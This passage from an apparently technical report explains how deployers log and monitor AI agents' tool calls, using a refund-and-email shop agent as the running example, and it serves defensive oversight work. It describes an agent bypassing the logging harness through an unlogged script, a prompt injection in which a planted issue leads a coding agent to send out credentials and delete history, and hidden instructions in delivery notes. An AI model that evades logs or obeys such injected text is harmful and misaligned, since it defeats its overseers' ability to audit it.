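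A second, independent log makes it possible to estimate coverage. Suppose that in one week the harness records 490 refunds, the gateway records 500, and 475 appear in both. The harness recorded 475 of the gateway's 500, so its estimated coverage is 95%. The gateway's is 475 out of 490, or about 97%. The estimated total is 490 × 500 ÷ 475, or about 516 refunds. The two logs together contain 515 different refunds, so by this estimate about one is missing from both.

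Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that calls missing from one log are no more likely than other calls to be missing from the second. Suppose the agent had also run a script that sent fifty refunds directly to the payment company. The harness and the gateway would both have missed them, so the estimate would still be 516, although the true total would be at least 565. The payment company's log would reveal the error, because every successful refund has to go through that company. The shop should therefore compare its own log with one kept at a point the agent cannot avoid.

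The comparison has to go both ways. A refund that appears only in the payment company's log is an action the harness did not record. A refund that appears only in the harness's log may have failed on the way, or the entry may be false. Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison by removing, changing or adding one entry in each of 66 records, then checking the records against an outside log. Using rules set before collecting the data, they detected 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

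A mismatch doesn't always have a clear cause. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Nobody can tell which without another record, such as one that identifies the program that sent the email.

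### When the log itself fails

Logging can fail, for example when a disk fills up or the connection to the log server drops. The agent can then either carry on without a record (failing open) or stop until logging works again (failing closed).

JD.AI, an agent that can edit files and run commands, fails open, meaning that it keeps working when logging fails. According to its documentation, *Audit logging*, the code that writes to each log destination catches and discards any error, because "audit failures must not disrupt the user's workflow". If the log server is down, the records are lost. For guaranteed delivery, the documentation recommends writing to a local file and forwarding the records from there. This protects against a network failure but not a full disk, since the code that writes to the local file also discards errors. AgentTrace fails open too, but it writes records to local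 files when it can't export them.

Failing open is usually reasonable for a tool that only reads data. If the shop's log server goes down for an hour, blocking every account lookup would leave customers without answers, while allowing the lookups would leave an hour of them unrecorded. A hospital that has to account for every access to a patient's file may choose to block lookups instead.

The case for failing closed is stronger for refunds and emails. The shop cannot unsend an email, and it would struggle to sort out a double refund without a record of either attempt. A customer can usually wait an hour for a $40 refund. But some actions that change something should go ahead even when the log fails. An agent that freezes stolen bank cards should keep working, for example, because a thief could empty an account while the agent waited.

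The shop can therefore choose a setting for each tool. To make refunds fail closed, the harness has to write a first record and send the refund request only after the log confirms that the record is stored. If the log fails after the refund has gone out, the shop still has a record that the refund was started, though not of its result, and can ask the payment company what happened. A harness that writes its only record afterwards would detect the failure only after the money had moved.

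Tools that fail open need an alarm that doesn't depend on the log, because an hour of failed logging looks the same there as an hour with no customers. Every few minutes, the shop could compare the number of calls at the gateway with the number in the harness's log, and alert an engineer if they differ.

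## Which actions to log, and at what level of detail

A deployer can record anything from the bare fact that a tool ran to the whole conversation behind the call. Five levels cover this range:

- Level 0 stores nothing.
- Level 1 stores metadata: the tool, the times, the identifiers and versions, the authority fields, the policy decision, and whether the call succeeded.
- Level 2 also stores the arguments.
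- Level 3 also stores the results.
- Level 4 also stores the model's context and any reasoning that the developer exposes.

The scale is specific to this report and is not an industry standard. For the $40 refund, Level 1 shows that the agent used issue_refund successfully for customer 20817 at 14:03. Level 2 adds the order number and the $40. Level 3 adds the reference number RF-88213, which the shop can check with the payment company. Level 4 adds the customer's complaint and everything else the model had received by then, including her account details.

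Even Level 1 logs can reveal private information. If a clinic's agent has a tool called book_hiv_test, the tool's name and the patient's number are enough to link the patient to an HIV test.

### How the levels compare with existing ones

Levels 0 to 3 closely follow the four audit levels in Kubernetes' *Auditing*. OpenTelemetry has separate switches instead of a scale. Celigo, whose software connects business systems and runs agents, has two main levels and a debug mode.

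| Level | Kubernetes | OpenTelemetry | Celigo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No span | No equivalent |
| 1 | Metadata | Default span | Basic |
| 2 | Request | Arguments turned on | No equivalent |
| 3 | RequestResponse | Results turned on | No equivalent |
| 4 | No equivalent | Messages and instructions turned on | Detailed |

The match with Kubernetes is close but not exact, because Kubernetes metadata names the resource accessed, such as a particular stored password, while a tool call's metadata names only the tool. The account that the agent read is in the arguments, so a deployer that copies a Kubernetes policy level for level will lose the record of whose data it was.

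Kubernetes logs nothing without a policy file. The policy is a list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request sets its logging level. If the shop's first rule put every tool at Level 1 and its second put refunds at Level 3, the second rule would never apply. The example policy from Kubernetes puts the catch-all rule last.

Celigo's basic logging level, the default, shows which tool ran, whether it succeeded and what it cost. The detailed level adds the tool's inputs and outputs, the agent's reasoning, and the raw request to the model and its reply. A customer who wants only the amount of each refund must also log the reasoning and the full prompts. Celigo advises customers to turn this level on only for deeper troubleshooting. An owner or administrator must first consent to storing the content, and an audit log records that consent. After that, anyone with permission to manage a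 workflow can turn on detailed logging for it and read what is stored.

### Setting the ordinary level of a tool

The ordinary level is the one that applies when nothing looks wrong. Four properties of a tool are enough to set it.

The level of detail depends first on whether the tool changes anything. Tools that only read start at Level 1. Tools that make changes start at Level 2, because a record of a refund is of little use without the amount and the account.

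If the shop can't undo a change the tool makes, the tool goes to Level 3, because the shop will need to know whether the change took place and may not be able to find out later.

A tool that reaches outside the organisation goes up one logging level, but no higher than Level 3. After a mistake, the shop can inspect its own database, but it has to rely on its records to find out what it sent to somebody else.

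The sensitivity of the data works in both directions. If a tool handles personal data, the shop needs at least Level 2, so that it can tell a customer whether the agent opened her account. But it should leave out sensitive content that it doesn't need, such as her address. For the example agent, with an extra tool that reads the shop's public returns policy, this gives:

| Tool | Changes anything? | Can the shop undo it? | Sensitive data | Reaches outside? | Ordinary level |
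|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read returns policy | No | Not applicable | None | No | 1 |
| Read account | No | Not applicable | Name, address, orders | No | 2 |
| Issue refund | Yes | Rarely | Account, amount | Yes | 3 |
| Send email | Yes | No | Text of the message | Yes | 3, with the text stored separately |
| Run script | Depends on the script | Depends on the script | Possibly anything | Possibly | 3, with passwords removed |

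No tool in the table is at Level 0. That level suits automatic checks that repeat every few seconds, but a call that a model makes is worth at least one line in the log.

The shop logs no tool at Level 4 either, because the model's context includes the results of earlier calls. If it logged refunds at Level 4, each refund record would contain the customer's address from the account lookup, even though the lookup itself is logged at Level 2.

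Google Cloud's *Audit policy* describes a similar approach in the company's Kubernetes service. The service generally logs requests that create, update or delete something at the RequestResponse level, and it doesn't log certain routine polling. It logs requests involving secrets at Metadata, even when they change something, because that rule comes before the general one. For ordinary reads, the page's summary gives the level as Metadata, but the rule it quotes sets it to Request.

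Deployers can sometimes rely on a tool's developer to describe these properties. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets developers attach hints about whether a tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it deals with outside parties. The protocol's defaults treat a tool with no hints as one that makes destructive changes and deals with outside parties, which would put it at Level 3 until somebody reviews it.

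The hints have limits as a guide to what to log. "Destructive" means the opposite of "additive", so it can miss irreversible actions such as sending an email, which destroys nothing but can't be undone. As of March 2026, there was no hint for sensitive data, although GitHub and OpenAI had drafted a proposal. A developer can also mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so under the protocol, clients should not trust hints from servers they don't already trust.

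A harder problem is that a tool's risk depends on the agent's other tools. The Model Context Protocol post cites the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's name for three abilities that are dangerous together: reading private data, receiving text from strangers and sending messages out. Anyone who controls the text can try to make the agent send out the data. The shop's agent has all three abilities, because it reads accounts, receives customers' messages and delivery notes, and sends email.

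Rating the account tool by itself misses the risk that an attacker might have hidden an instruction in the delivery notes, which the log leaves out at Level 2. The shop could store the delivery notes and still leave out the address and phone number. In practice a deployer will need a level for each tool and a short list of exceptions.

### How much data each level produces

Suppose a large deployer's agents make 400,000 tool calls a day, and the average record is 0.5 KB at Level 1, 2 KB at Level 2, 20 KB at Level 3 and 200 KB at Level 4. These sizes are illustrative, not measured.

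| Level of every call | Size of a record | Each day | Kept for 30 days | Kept for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 KB | 0.2 GB | 6 GB | 73 GB |
| 2 | 2 KB | 0.8 GB | 24 GB | 292 GB |
| 3 | 20 KB | 8 GB | 240 GB | 2.9 TB |
| 4 | 200 KB | 80 GB | 2.4 TB | 29.2 TB |

For comparison, *TraceLab* (2026), a study of how coding agents use language models, collected 432,510 tool calls, an average of about 101 per session. The illustration therefore involves roughly that many tool calls every day.

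Level 4 is so much larger partly because the model receives the whole conversation again at every step. If each of ten calls adds 20 KB to the context, a log that stores the full context each time records 20 KB, then 40 KB, and so on up to 200 KB, for a total of 1,100 KB. A log that stores only the new text at each step needs 200 KB for the same information.

The design of the agent framework can affect storage as much as the level of detail does. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) gave several frameworks the same task, reading 182.7 KB of material in three steps and writing one answer. LlamaIndex stored 1.03 times the size of the material, and InfiAgent stored 6.86 times. LangGraph saves its state at every step, so it stored 3.24 times the size of the material when the model made all its reads in one turn and 7.40 times when the model made one read per turn. At InfiAgent's ratio, a 20 KB record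 would take up 137 KB.

The illustration somewhat supports Srikumar and Nguyen's cost objection at Level 4, but gives it little support at the lower levels. A year of Level 1 records would fit on a cheap laptop. *Soei* (2026), which describes a logging system for coding agents, reduced 76.1 MB of one developer's raw transcripts to a 15.2 MB log covering five months of work, and it rejects the cost objection at that scale, though one developer is a much easier case than a bank. The shop's volume would probably be lower than the table suggests, because the tools that need Level 3 mostly return short results. A refund returns one line, while an account lookup may return years of orders.

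### What goes wrong when a log records too much

A log copies whatever passes through the agent, including passwords. *Soei* found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 raw records, from 16 of 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records were prompts that a person had typed. The rest were 654 messages from the agents and 628 tool arguments, because agents repeat secrets in their messages and paste them into commands.

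Some of the 1,326 matches may only resemble credentials, but 208 were high-confidence. Those 208 came from five tokens (strings that work like passwords), an average of about 42 matches per token. Anyone removing a leaked secret from a log has to find every copy.

A shop can't judge what its log contains by reading the agent's replies. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, agents passed unfiltered sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. In more than 65% of scenarios, sensitive data ended up in a tool's input or the logs while the reply to the user contained none. The benchmark is designed to find leaks, so ordinary customer service might produce fewer.

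A detailed log is worth stealing. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log may hold the full task, the agent's reasoning, personal data the agent retrieved and details of its permissions. An attacker who wants a shop's customer data could look for it in the log instead of breaking into the customer database, which the shop presumably guards well. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file with weaker protection than an operating system gives its own logs, and that a malicious tool can overwrite it. A tool that can overwrite the log can usually read it too, so it could also steal the data inside.

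Logs also expose users' private information to the deployer's own staff. An engineer investigating slow refunds doesn't need to read a customer's explanation of why she can't pay her rent, but a Level 4 log includes that explanation next to the timings.

Finally, a detailed trace can reveal how a company works. Xu, He and Fung (2026) showed in *RedAct* that other models can learn private formulas, thresholds and strategies from an agent's traces alone. A competitor or fraudster could learn from the shop's traces which refunds the agent approves without question.

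### Redaction and field lists

Redaction replaces sensitive values before anyone can read them. In a simple example, Zscaler's server hides any argument whose name contains a word such as "password" or "key". Zscaler accepts that this will also hide harmless arguments, such as one called "keyword". Because the server checks only the name, it misses sensitive text in other fields, such as a password in the body of an email, and the documentation warns that such text will appear in the log.

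Software can also look for patterns in the values themselves. It can recognise most card numbers anywhere in a text because they have a known length and a check digit, but no pattern will reliably find a sentence about a customer's illness.

It also matters whether secrets are removed before or after a record is stored. If the shop stores the raw record and hides the password only on screen, the password is still on the disk and in every backup. *Soei* filters records before storing them, and its log contained no credential-like strings, although the filter and the count of those strings could both have missed a secret in an unfamiliar format.

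For structured data, a list of fields to keep is safer than a list of fields to hide, because new fields stay out of the log by default. Suppose the payment company adds the customer's date of birth to its replies. With a list of fields to hide, the shop would log the date of birth until somebody noticed.

A short list may omit something the shop will need. Nian and colleagues prove that leaving a single required field out of every relevant record can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, the shop may have a rule that refunds go only to the signed-in customer's account. If it redacts the account number from the refund's arguments, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the rule. The shop should therefore write down its rules first and keep every field needed to check them.

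Careful redaction can remove a lot from a log without making it useless. Xu and colleagues rewrote traces to hide private procedures while keeping the evidence an auditor needs. On their normalized measure, methods that learn from traces gained 44.7% to 67.1% of the private skill from the raw versions, but did worse than a model without the skill when they used the rewritten ones. Personal data may be harder to separate, because the account number that identifies a customer is often part of the evidence the auditor needs.

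### Storing a hash in place of the content

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a slightly different text gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to calculate the text from the string. A shop could store the hash of an email in its log instead of the email itself.

A logged hash of each email lets the shop settle a dispute about wording. If a customer produces an email that promises her a $400 refund, the shop can hash her copy and compare it with the logged hash. If the hashes match, her copy is what the agent sent. Otherwise the texts differ, though perhaps only by an extra space. The shop can't recover the email from the hash if neither side kept a copy.

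Hashes also show when a value repeats. Two refunds for the same order have the same hash in the order field, so a monitor could find the double refund without seeing the order number. It could not check whether a hashed amount is above $100, because a hash doesn't show how large the original number was.

Hashing gives little protection to short or guessable values. There are only 10,000 possible refund amounts between $0.01 and $100.00. Anyone with the log can hash all 10,000 in less than a second and see which one matches. The same attack can work on 16-digit card numbers. Receipts often show the last four digits, and the first six identify the bank, which leaves six unknown. The check digit rules out nine in ten of the combinations, so only 100,000 remain.

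Hashing several fields together protects them less than one might expect. A five-digit account number, a four-digit order number and an amount of up to $100, counted in cents, have 10 trillion possible combinations. A machine that tests a billion a second could try them all in under three hours.

A better method is a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation. Someone who steals the log can't test guesses without the key, and equal values still give equal hashes. The shop has to store the key separately from the log, because anyone who has both can test guesses.

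### Separate storage and short retention

When the shop may need the content again, it can follow OpenTelemetry's advice for production systems: store the content separately and keep only a reference to it in the main log. The separate store can then have its own access controls. OpenTelemetry considers keeping content in the main log best suited to cases, such as testing before release, where the volume is manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are met.

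When a shop's agent emails a customer, the main log could record that it sent an email at 14:04, and an encrypted store could hold the text. Engineers could read the log, but only investigators could open the store. If the shop encrypts each customer's content with a different key, it can erase one customer's data, including the copies in backups, by destroying that customer's key. Encryption gives little protection if the keys are on the same machine as the store.

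*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes giving each kind of reader a different view of the log. A developer would see detailed steps and errors, and an auditor would see policy versions and the scope of credentials. A person affected by an action would see only that action, the reason given for it, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy.

Short retention limits the damage when the other protections fail. A thief who copies a log with 30 days of content gets about a twelfth as much as from a log with a year of it. Celigo lets customers choose between 7 and 180 days, with 30 as the default. But some problems take longer to appear. A 30-day log won't help if a customer disputes a refund after three months.

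The shop can keep different kinds of data for different lengths of time. It could keep Level 1 records for a year, refund amounts and references until the deadline for disputes has passed, and the text of emails for 30 days, unless the law requires longer. In the illustration, a year of Level 1 records takes up less space than ten days of Level 3 records.

### Recording everything or as little as possible

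The argument for recording everything is that nobody knows in advance what will matter. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that reads a software project's reported issues. One issue contains instructions to send the developer's cloud credentials to an outsider and delete the project's history, and the agent follows them. The log contains only tool calls that look legitimate. Explaining them requires the text of the issue, which the agent got from a read-only call and which few people would have chosen to store. Nian and colleagues add that an investigator can sometimes reconstruct part of what happened but can't fill in fields that were never recorded.

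TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of corporate security, lists the user's input, the output, every tool call and the model's reasoning among the things a log must contain. It applies the same requirements to a tool that reads opening hours as to one that moves money.

However, Wang and colleagues conclude that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence. A log might contain every word of the refund conversation but not which credential the agent used. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the trace of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. The loss of privacy, meanwhile, is certain, because every customer's data goes into the log even though only a few conversations will ever need an investigation.

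*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build systems that can capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. It recommends that deployers configure the logging to suit the agent's setting. This division is sensible because deployers can choose only from the logging features that developers have built.

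The argument for logging details because nobody knows which will matter is strongest for metadata, such as a credential's name or a rule's version. These details add only a few bytes, reveal little about the customer, and may be impossible to find out later, so the shop should record them for every call. The argument is weakest for the passwords and keys themselves, since an investigator almost never needs their values.

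Results and messages fall in between, and the best choice for them depends on how quickly the shop tends to discover its mistakes. If most complaints arrive within two weeks, the shop could keep full results in the encrypted store for that long and then delete everything except the fields on its list. That would preserve the hidden instruction in a delivery note long enough for somebody to find it, but a leak would expose two weeks of customer data. A shop that finds this too risky can log less by default and raise the level of detail when something looks wrong during a run, but earlier calls will stay at the lower level.

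## How a policy raises the level of detail

The shop's ordinary logging levels suit most conversations, but they leave out the full exchange and any reasoning, which an investigator will want if a customer tries to trick the agent into a refund. A logging policy can therefore include rules that raise the level for a limited scope and time. Raising the level this way is called an escalation, and the condition that starts it is called a trigger.

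### The algorithm

The steps are the same for every trigger:

```
when the agent requests a tool call, and again when the result returns:

  1. for each rule that matches the call, the run so far or the agent:
         open an escalation with the rule's level, scope and expiry
         (or extend the expiry, if the rule already has one open)
         log the change and the reason for it

  2. close every escalation that has expired, and log the return

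  3. level = the highest of the tool's ordinary level and
             every open escalation whose scope covers this call

  4. if a cap applies to the run, level = the lower of level and the cap

write the record at that level
```

The harness checks the rules twice because some triggers depend on the arguments and others on the result. It still has the whole call in memory when the result arrives, so it can store the triggering call in full.

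Suppose a customer asks for a $500 refund and the harness denies the call. A rule for denied refunds matches and opens an escalation to Level 4 for the rest of the run. When the agent next reads an account, the tool's ordinary level is 2 and the open escalation is at 4, so the harness writes the record at Level 4. The escalation closes when the run ends, and the next customer's conversation starts at the ordinary levels. The harness also logs the change itself:

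```
changed      2026-10-05 15:20:44 UTC
scope        run-8c02
level        ordinary levels, raised to 4
rule         denied-refund, version 3
reason       call-05 denied, $500.00 is over the $100 limit
expires      end of run
```

The trace contains reasoning only from 15:20 onwards, and without this entry an investigator might conclude that the agent generated none before then.

A policy can raise the level of detail for one call, one run, every run of an agent, or every agent that uses a particular credential. The last option is useful if the shop suspects that somebody is misusing refund-key-12 but doesn't know which of its agents is involved. A wide scope also means logging more detail about many customers unrelated to the problem, so it should expire quickly.

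Kubernetes stops at the first rule that matches, but here the highest level among the matching rules applies. The order of the rules therefore doesn't matter, and a general rule can't prevent a stricter one below it from applying. But a new rule can only add detail, so the algorithm also has a cap. A clinic could cap the level of detail for any run in which its agent has booked an HIV test. The cap has to cover the run rather than just the booking tool, because a Level 4 record of any later call would include the booking from the model's context.

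*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes a similar mix of scope and expiry. A language model judges each new task that an agent proposes, and the task goes to a person if the model's estimate of the risk, or of its own uncertainty, is too high. In one example, a security agent proposes cutting off a hacked database. An analyst approves, and the agent receives a credential that lasts about ten minutes, with heavy auditing turned on. The extra logging can end when the credential expires. The paper works through two such cases by hand and reports no measurements.

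### Eight triggers

| Trigger | Example rule at the shop | Level | Scope and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tool or agent | A new version of the agent | 3 | The agent, for one week |
| Argument pattern | A refund between $90 and $100 | 4 | The call |
| Sequence | An account lookup, then an email to an address that isn't on the account | 4 | The run |
| Risk score | A score of 0.7 or more | 4 | The run |
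| Departure from past behaviour | Refunds rise from 10% to 40% of the agent's calls | 3 | The agent, for one day |
| Denied call | The harness refuses a $500 refund | 4 | The run |
| Human request | A supervisor suspects misuse of refund-key-12 | 4 | Every agent with that key, for one day |
| Random selection | Two runs in every hundred | 4 | The run |

A rule that runs during a tool call can use details that the log doesn't keep. For example, the harness can compare an email's recipient with the customer's address even if the log stores neither. A rule that runs on stored records can use only what was logged at the ordinary level of detail.

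Listing a tool or agent in the policy is the simplest way to trigger more detail, because nobody has to detect anything. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring system for deciding which agents need closer attention. It rates twelve abilities from 0 to 3, grouped under autonomy, adaptability and continuity, and divides the total by 36. An agent with a total of 10 scores 0.28, which puts it in the second of four tiers. The index mainly measures how capable an agent is rather than how much damage it could do, so an agent that pays million-dollar invoices by a fixed routine could score low.

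Argument patterns take little computation to check, but they produce many false alarms. The example rules in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) match file paths outside the agent's workspace and commands that erase a disk. Sigdel and Baral also tested a detector for secrets in tool results, which found 87.5% of the planted secrets, but only about one in six of its matches was real. If the shop used a pattern of similar quality as a trigger, it would store about five harmless calls in full for each one it wanted.

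A sequence trigger has to keep track of earlier calls. The framework by Wang, Singhal and colleagues does this with a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states and moves between them when certain events occur. In their example, a bank transfer moves the machine from "idle" to "pending approval". If a manager approves the transfer within 60 seconds, the sequence is complete. Otherwise, the machine reports a violation. They say that late records can hide a violation but never create a false one. This seems doubtful even in their example, because an approval whose record arrives too late would look like a missing approval.

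The shop's machine would move to "has read an account" after a lookup, and the trigger would fire if the agent then emailed an address that isn't on that account. The trigger needs the address condition because the agent reads an account and sends an email in most ordinary conversations. The shop also needs a separate machine for each run. MI9 keeps one for each agent, but an agent that serves many customers at once could read one customer's account and then email another about her own order, which would look like a leak.

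Some harm is visible only when calls are added up. The shop could escalate when refunds to one account pass $200 in a day, so a series of forty $99 refunds would trigger escalation at the third. *RATION* (2026), a system that controls agents' access to tools, keeps such running totals and checks each proposed call against them before the call runs. Surapani and colleagues name limits on totals as one of two main unsolved problems in agent authorization. The other is enforcing rules while an agent runs.

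### Departures from past behaviour

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends learning which tools the agent in each deployment normally uses, how often, and with what arguments. A sudden rise in deletions or an unusual amount of outgoing data can then raise an alarm.

MI9 compares an agent's recent behaviour with its past behaviour on the same kind of task. One of its measures is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p is a tool's usual share of the agent's calls, q is its share today, and m is the average of the two, the divergence is

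½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where the sums run over all the tools. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no tool in common. Suppose the shop's agent normally makes 60% lookups, 10% refunds and 30% emails, and today it makes 40% lookups, 40% refunds and 20% emails. The divergence is about 0.09. That number means little by itself, so the shop has to compare it with the numbers for ordinary days. If those are around 0.01, today is unusual.

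Unusual behaviour can be harmless, however. A rush of returns after Christmas would give the same result. Wang, Singhal and colleagues treat a change in behaviour as a risk factor rather than a violation, and suggest closer monitoring as one possible response. This approach suits escalation well because a false alarm would use some of the shop's storage and reduce its customers' privacy somewhat, but no customer would lose a refund.

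*TraceAegis* (2025) looks for abnormal runs using only the tools' inputs and outputs and the order of the calls. A gateway can collect all of these, so a deployer could use the method on a vendor's agent without access to its prompts or reasoning. *TrajAD* (2026) altered records of successful runs to create abnormal ones, and found that general-purpose language models had difficulty telling them from the normal runs.

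### Denied calls and human requests

A denied call is good evidence that something unusual is happening, and the harness already detects it. An honest customer can cause one by asking for more than the limit, so the rule will record some innocent people. The shop could narrow the rule to runs in which the agent makes another refund request after the denial, but it would then miss the first attempt.

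People can act on information that isn't available to any rule, such as a phone call from an angry customer. A person's request for more detail needs an expiry more than any other trigger, because that person may forget it or leave the company.

### A risk score for one refund

Sigdel and Baral combine several signs in one score:

R = w_t · r(tool) + w_a · r(args) + w_c · r(context)

Each r is the risk rating of one aspect of the call, and each w is that aspect's weight. In their design, a person must approve the call if R reaches a threshold. The shop could use the same score to raise the level of detail instead.

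The paper gives no weights, so the following numbers are invented. Let the weights be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ratings run from 0 to 1, and the threshold be 0.7. The shop rates the refund tool at 0.8. It rates the arguments by dividing the amount by the $100 limit, so a $40 refund gets 0.4. An ordinary conversation gets 0.1 for context. The $40 refund then scores

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54

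and the shop logs it at its ordinary Level 3. Now suppose the agent has already requested a refund for this order and received a network error. The shop rates that context at 1.0, and the score rises to 0.72. The harness logs the second request, which may pay the customer twice, at Level 4.

A sum can be low even when one of its ratings is high. Context can add at most 0.2 here, so even the most suspicious conversation would never escalate a call to a harmless tool with harmless arguments. For tasks that use several tools, Fleming and colleagues suggest the more cautious method of taking the highest tool rating. Their security agent needs one tool rated 9.5 out of 10 and another rated 7, so its task is rated 9.5. But if the shop took the highest of its three ratings, every refund would score at least 0.8 and escalate. The shop would do better to write separate rules for serious signs, such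 as a denied call, and use the score for combinations of weaker ones.

Sigdel and Baral tested their controls by replaying 225 scripted runs without a language model. Adding approvals and redaction to the next strictest setting increased the share of unsafe calls blocked from 59.7% to 68.1%, but reduced the share of tasks completed from 13.3% to 6.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they illustrate the danger that a low approval threshold will block legitimate work. The shop can set a lower threshold for logging, because a refund that is logged in more detail still goes through.

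### Detail from before the trigger

An escalation begins when the trigger fires, usually after the cause of the trouble has occurred. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Benefit of Hindsight* that, in ordinary software, turning on detailed tracing after a symptom appears is too late to capture the events that led to it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a tracing service that normally records a small share of requests, chosen when each one starts (head sampling). AWS (2025) introduced a feature that temporarily raises this share after errors or delays, which helps only if the problem happens again. In an example from AWS's *Configuring adaptive sampling*, the share rises from 5% of requests to as much as 25%. The increase can start within about ten seconds and lasts up to a minute. This is useful when a broken server fails thousands of times in a row, but less so when an agent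 emails one customer's address to a stranger, because the agent may not do it again in the next minute, or ever.

Escalating to Level 4 recovers some information that earlier records left out, because the model's context usually still contains the earlier messages and results. Suppose an instruction hidden in an order's delivery notes leads the agent to request a $500 refund, the request is denied, and the denial triggers Level 4. The record of the refund request will include the delivery notes, even though the record of the account lookup left them out. Escalating to Level 3 would not recover them.

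The context is an incomplete history, though. The harness may have shortened a long conversation to fit the model's limit, reasoning from earlier turns may be missing, and a sub-agent has its own context. If the harness corrected an account number before sending it to the payment company, the context may show only the original. And if the first sign of trouble is a complaint the next day, the run is over and it is too late to raise its level of detail.

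### Keeping a short buffer

One remedy is to store a record of every call at Level 4 in a temporary buffer and delete the record unless a trigger fires. Zhang and colleagues built such a system, Hindsight, for software that runs on many machines. Each machine writes full trace data to its own memory and overwrites the oldest data. When a program detects an error or a delay, Hindsight follows the request from machine to machine and saves every part of its trace.

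Zhang and colleagues tested Hindsight on a simulated service with 93 components, based on data from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They marked 1% of requests at random as problem cases. Head sampling at 1% caught about 1% of them, while Hindsight caught 99% to 100% at every load. Hindsight reduced the service's maximum throughput by less than 3.5%. With its default of 1 GB of memory on each machine, it can retrieve data from about the last minute.

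A one-minute buffer is too short for many agents, since a customer may take longer to answer a question. But agents produce much less data. The large deployer in the earlier illustration would produce 80 GB a day at Level 4, or slightly under 1 MB a second, whereas Hindsight can handle more than 200 MB a second on each machine. At the deployer's rate, 1 GB would hold about 18 minutes of data, and an 80 GB disk would hold a full day. The deployer can choose the buffer's length to suit how late its triggers fire. If the shop's agent hands refunds to a payments agent on another machine, both machines need buffers of that length, because the trace will have a gap as soon as either one deletes its part.

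Holding data in a buffer still counts as collecting it, and while the buffer lasts, it carries the same privacy risks as any other Level 4 log. A nightly backup may also copy the buffer, in which case deleting the buffer leaves a copy behind. Zhang and colleagues count it as an advantage that Hindsight's buffer survives when the application crashes, but this also means the data remains available to anyone who can get into the machine. The shop should remove passwords before anything enters the buffer and restrict access to it as strictly as to the encrypted store. It also can't tell customers that it records only metadata if it keeps every conversation in full for a day.

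How much the shop deletes depends on its triggers. If a rule matches half of all runs, the shop will keep half of what it promised to delete.

### Deciding after the run ends

Tail sampling is the other remedy. Software gathers all the records of a run in one place and decides whether to keep them once the run is over, so it can use facts that don't exist until then. For example, it could keep every run in which the closing message mentions one refund but the payment company confirmed two.

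OpenTelemetry offers software for this, which its *Tail Sampling Processor* lists as beta. SigNoz, a monitoring company, explains that the software keeps a trace if any rule selects it, unless another rule drops it. This is close to the algorithm above, with the drop rule in place of the cap. The shop should make one change and reduce the unselected runs to their ordinary levels instead of deleting them, because otherwise most refunds would leave no record.

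The main difficulty with agents is knowing how long to wait. Grafana's *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling* lists a default of 30 seconds from the first record of a trace, with room for 50,000 traces in memory. Elastic, another monitoring company, notes that if a trace takes longer than the wait, the software decides with part of it missing. The shop's customer might spend two minutes looking for her order number, and the software would decide before the agent had requested the refund. The shop would have to set the wait to the length of its longest conversations, perhaps an hour. OpenTelemetry's software counts late records and traces it had to drop early, so the shop can check whether its wait is long enough.

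A longer wait requires more memory, and Elastic has contributed two changes to reduce memory use. One stores waiting traces on disk. The other checks each record as it arrives, so a single denied refund is enough to keep the run. A harmless record isn't enough to discard the run, because a later one may still match a rule. In Elastic's test, the two changes together cut the program's total memory use by 52% and one part of it by 65%, the figure in Elastic's headline, but raised processor use by about 90%.

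Tail sampling also puts a heavy load on the network and the central collector, because every record has to reach the collector. In Zhang and colleagues' test, which used a limited number of collectors, it caught nearly all the problem cases at 1,000 requests a second but only 28% at 3,000. A company could buy more collectors. The illustrative deployer averages fewer than five tool calls a second, so the load is unlikely to be a problem for it.

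For the shop, a buffer and tail sampling affect privacy equally, since both briefly store everything. A buffer can save a run that is still in progress, so it suits a monitor that has to react immediately. Tail sampling suits rules that need the whole run. Neither helps with a complaint that arrives after the records have been deleted.

### How much data escalation stores

The large deployer's calls would take up 80 GB a day at Level 4 or 0.2 GB at Level 1. If it escalates 2% of its runs to Level 4 and keeps the rest at Level 1, it stores 0.02 × 80 + 0.98 × 0.2 ≈ 1.8 GB a day.

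| Share of runs at Level 4 | Stored each day |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 GB |
| 2% | 1.8 GB |
| 10% | 8.2 GB |
| 50% | 40.1 GB |
| 100% | 80 GB |

Nearly all of the 1.8 GB comes from the escalated runs, so the total depends mainly on the share of runs that escalate. The calculation assumes these runs are of average length, but they will probably be longer, because a longer run has more chances to match a rule. If they have three times as many calls as the average run, the total is about 5 GB. A one-day buffer would add another 80 GB, but that amount stays constant while the permanent log grows.

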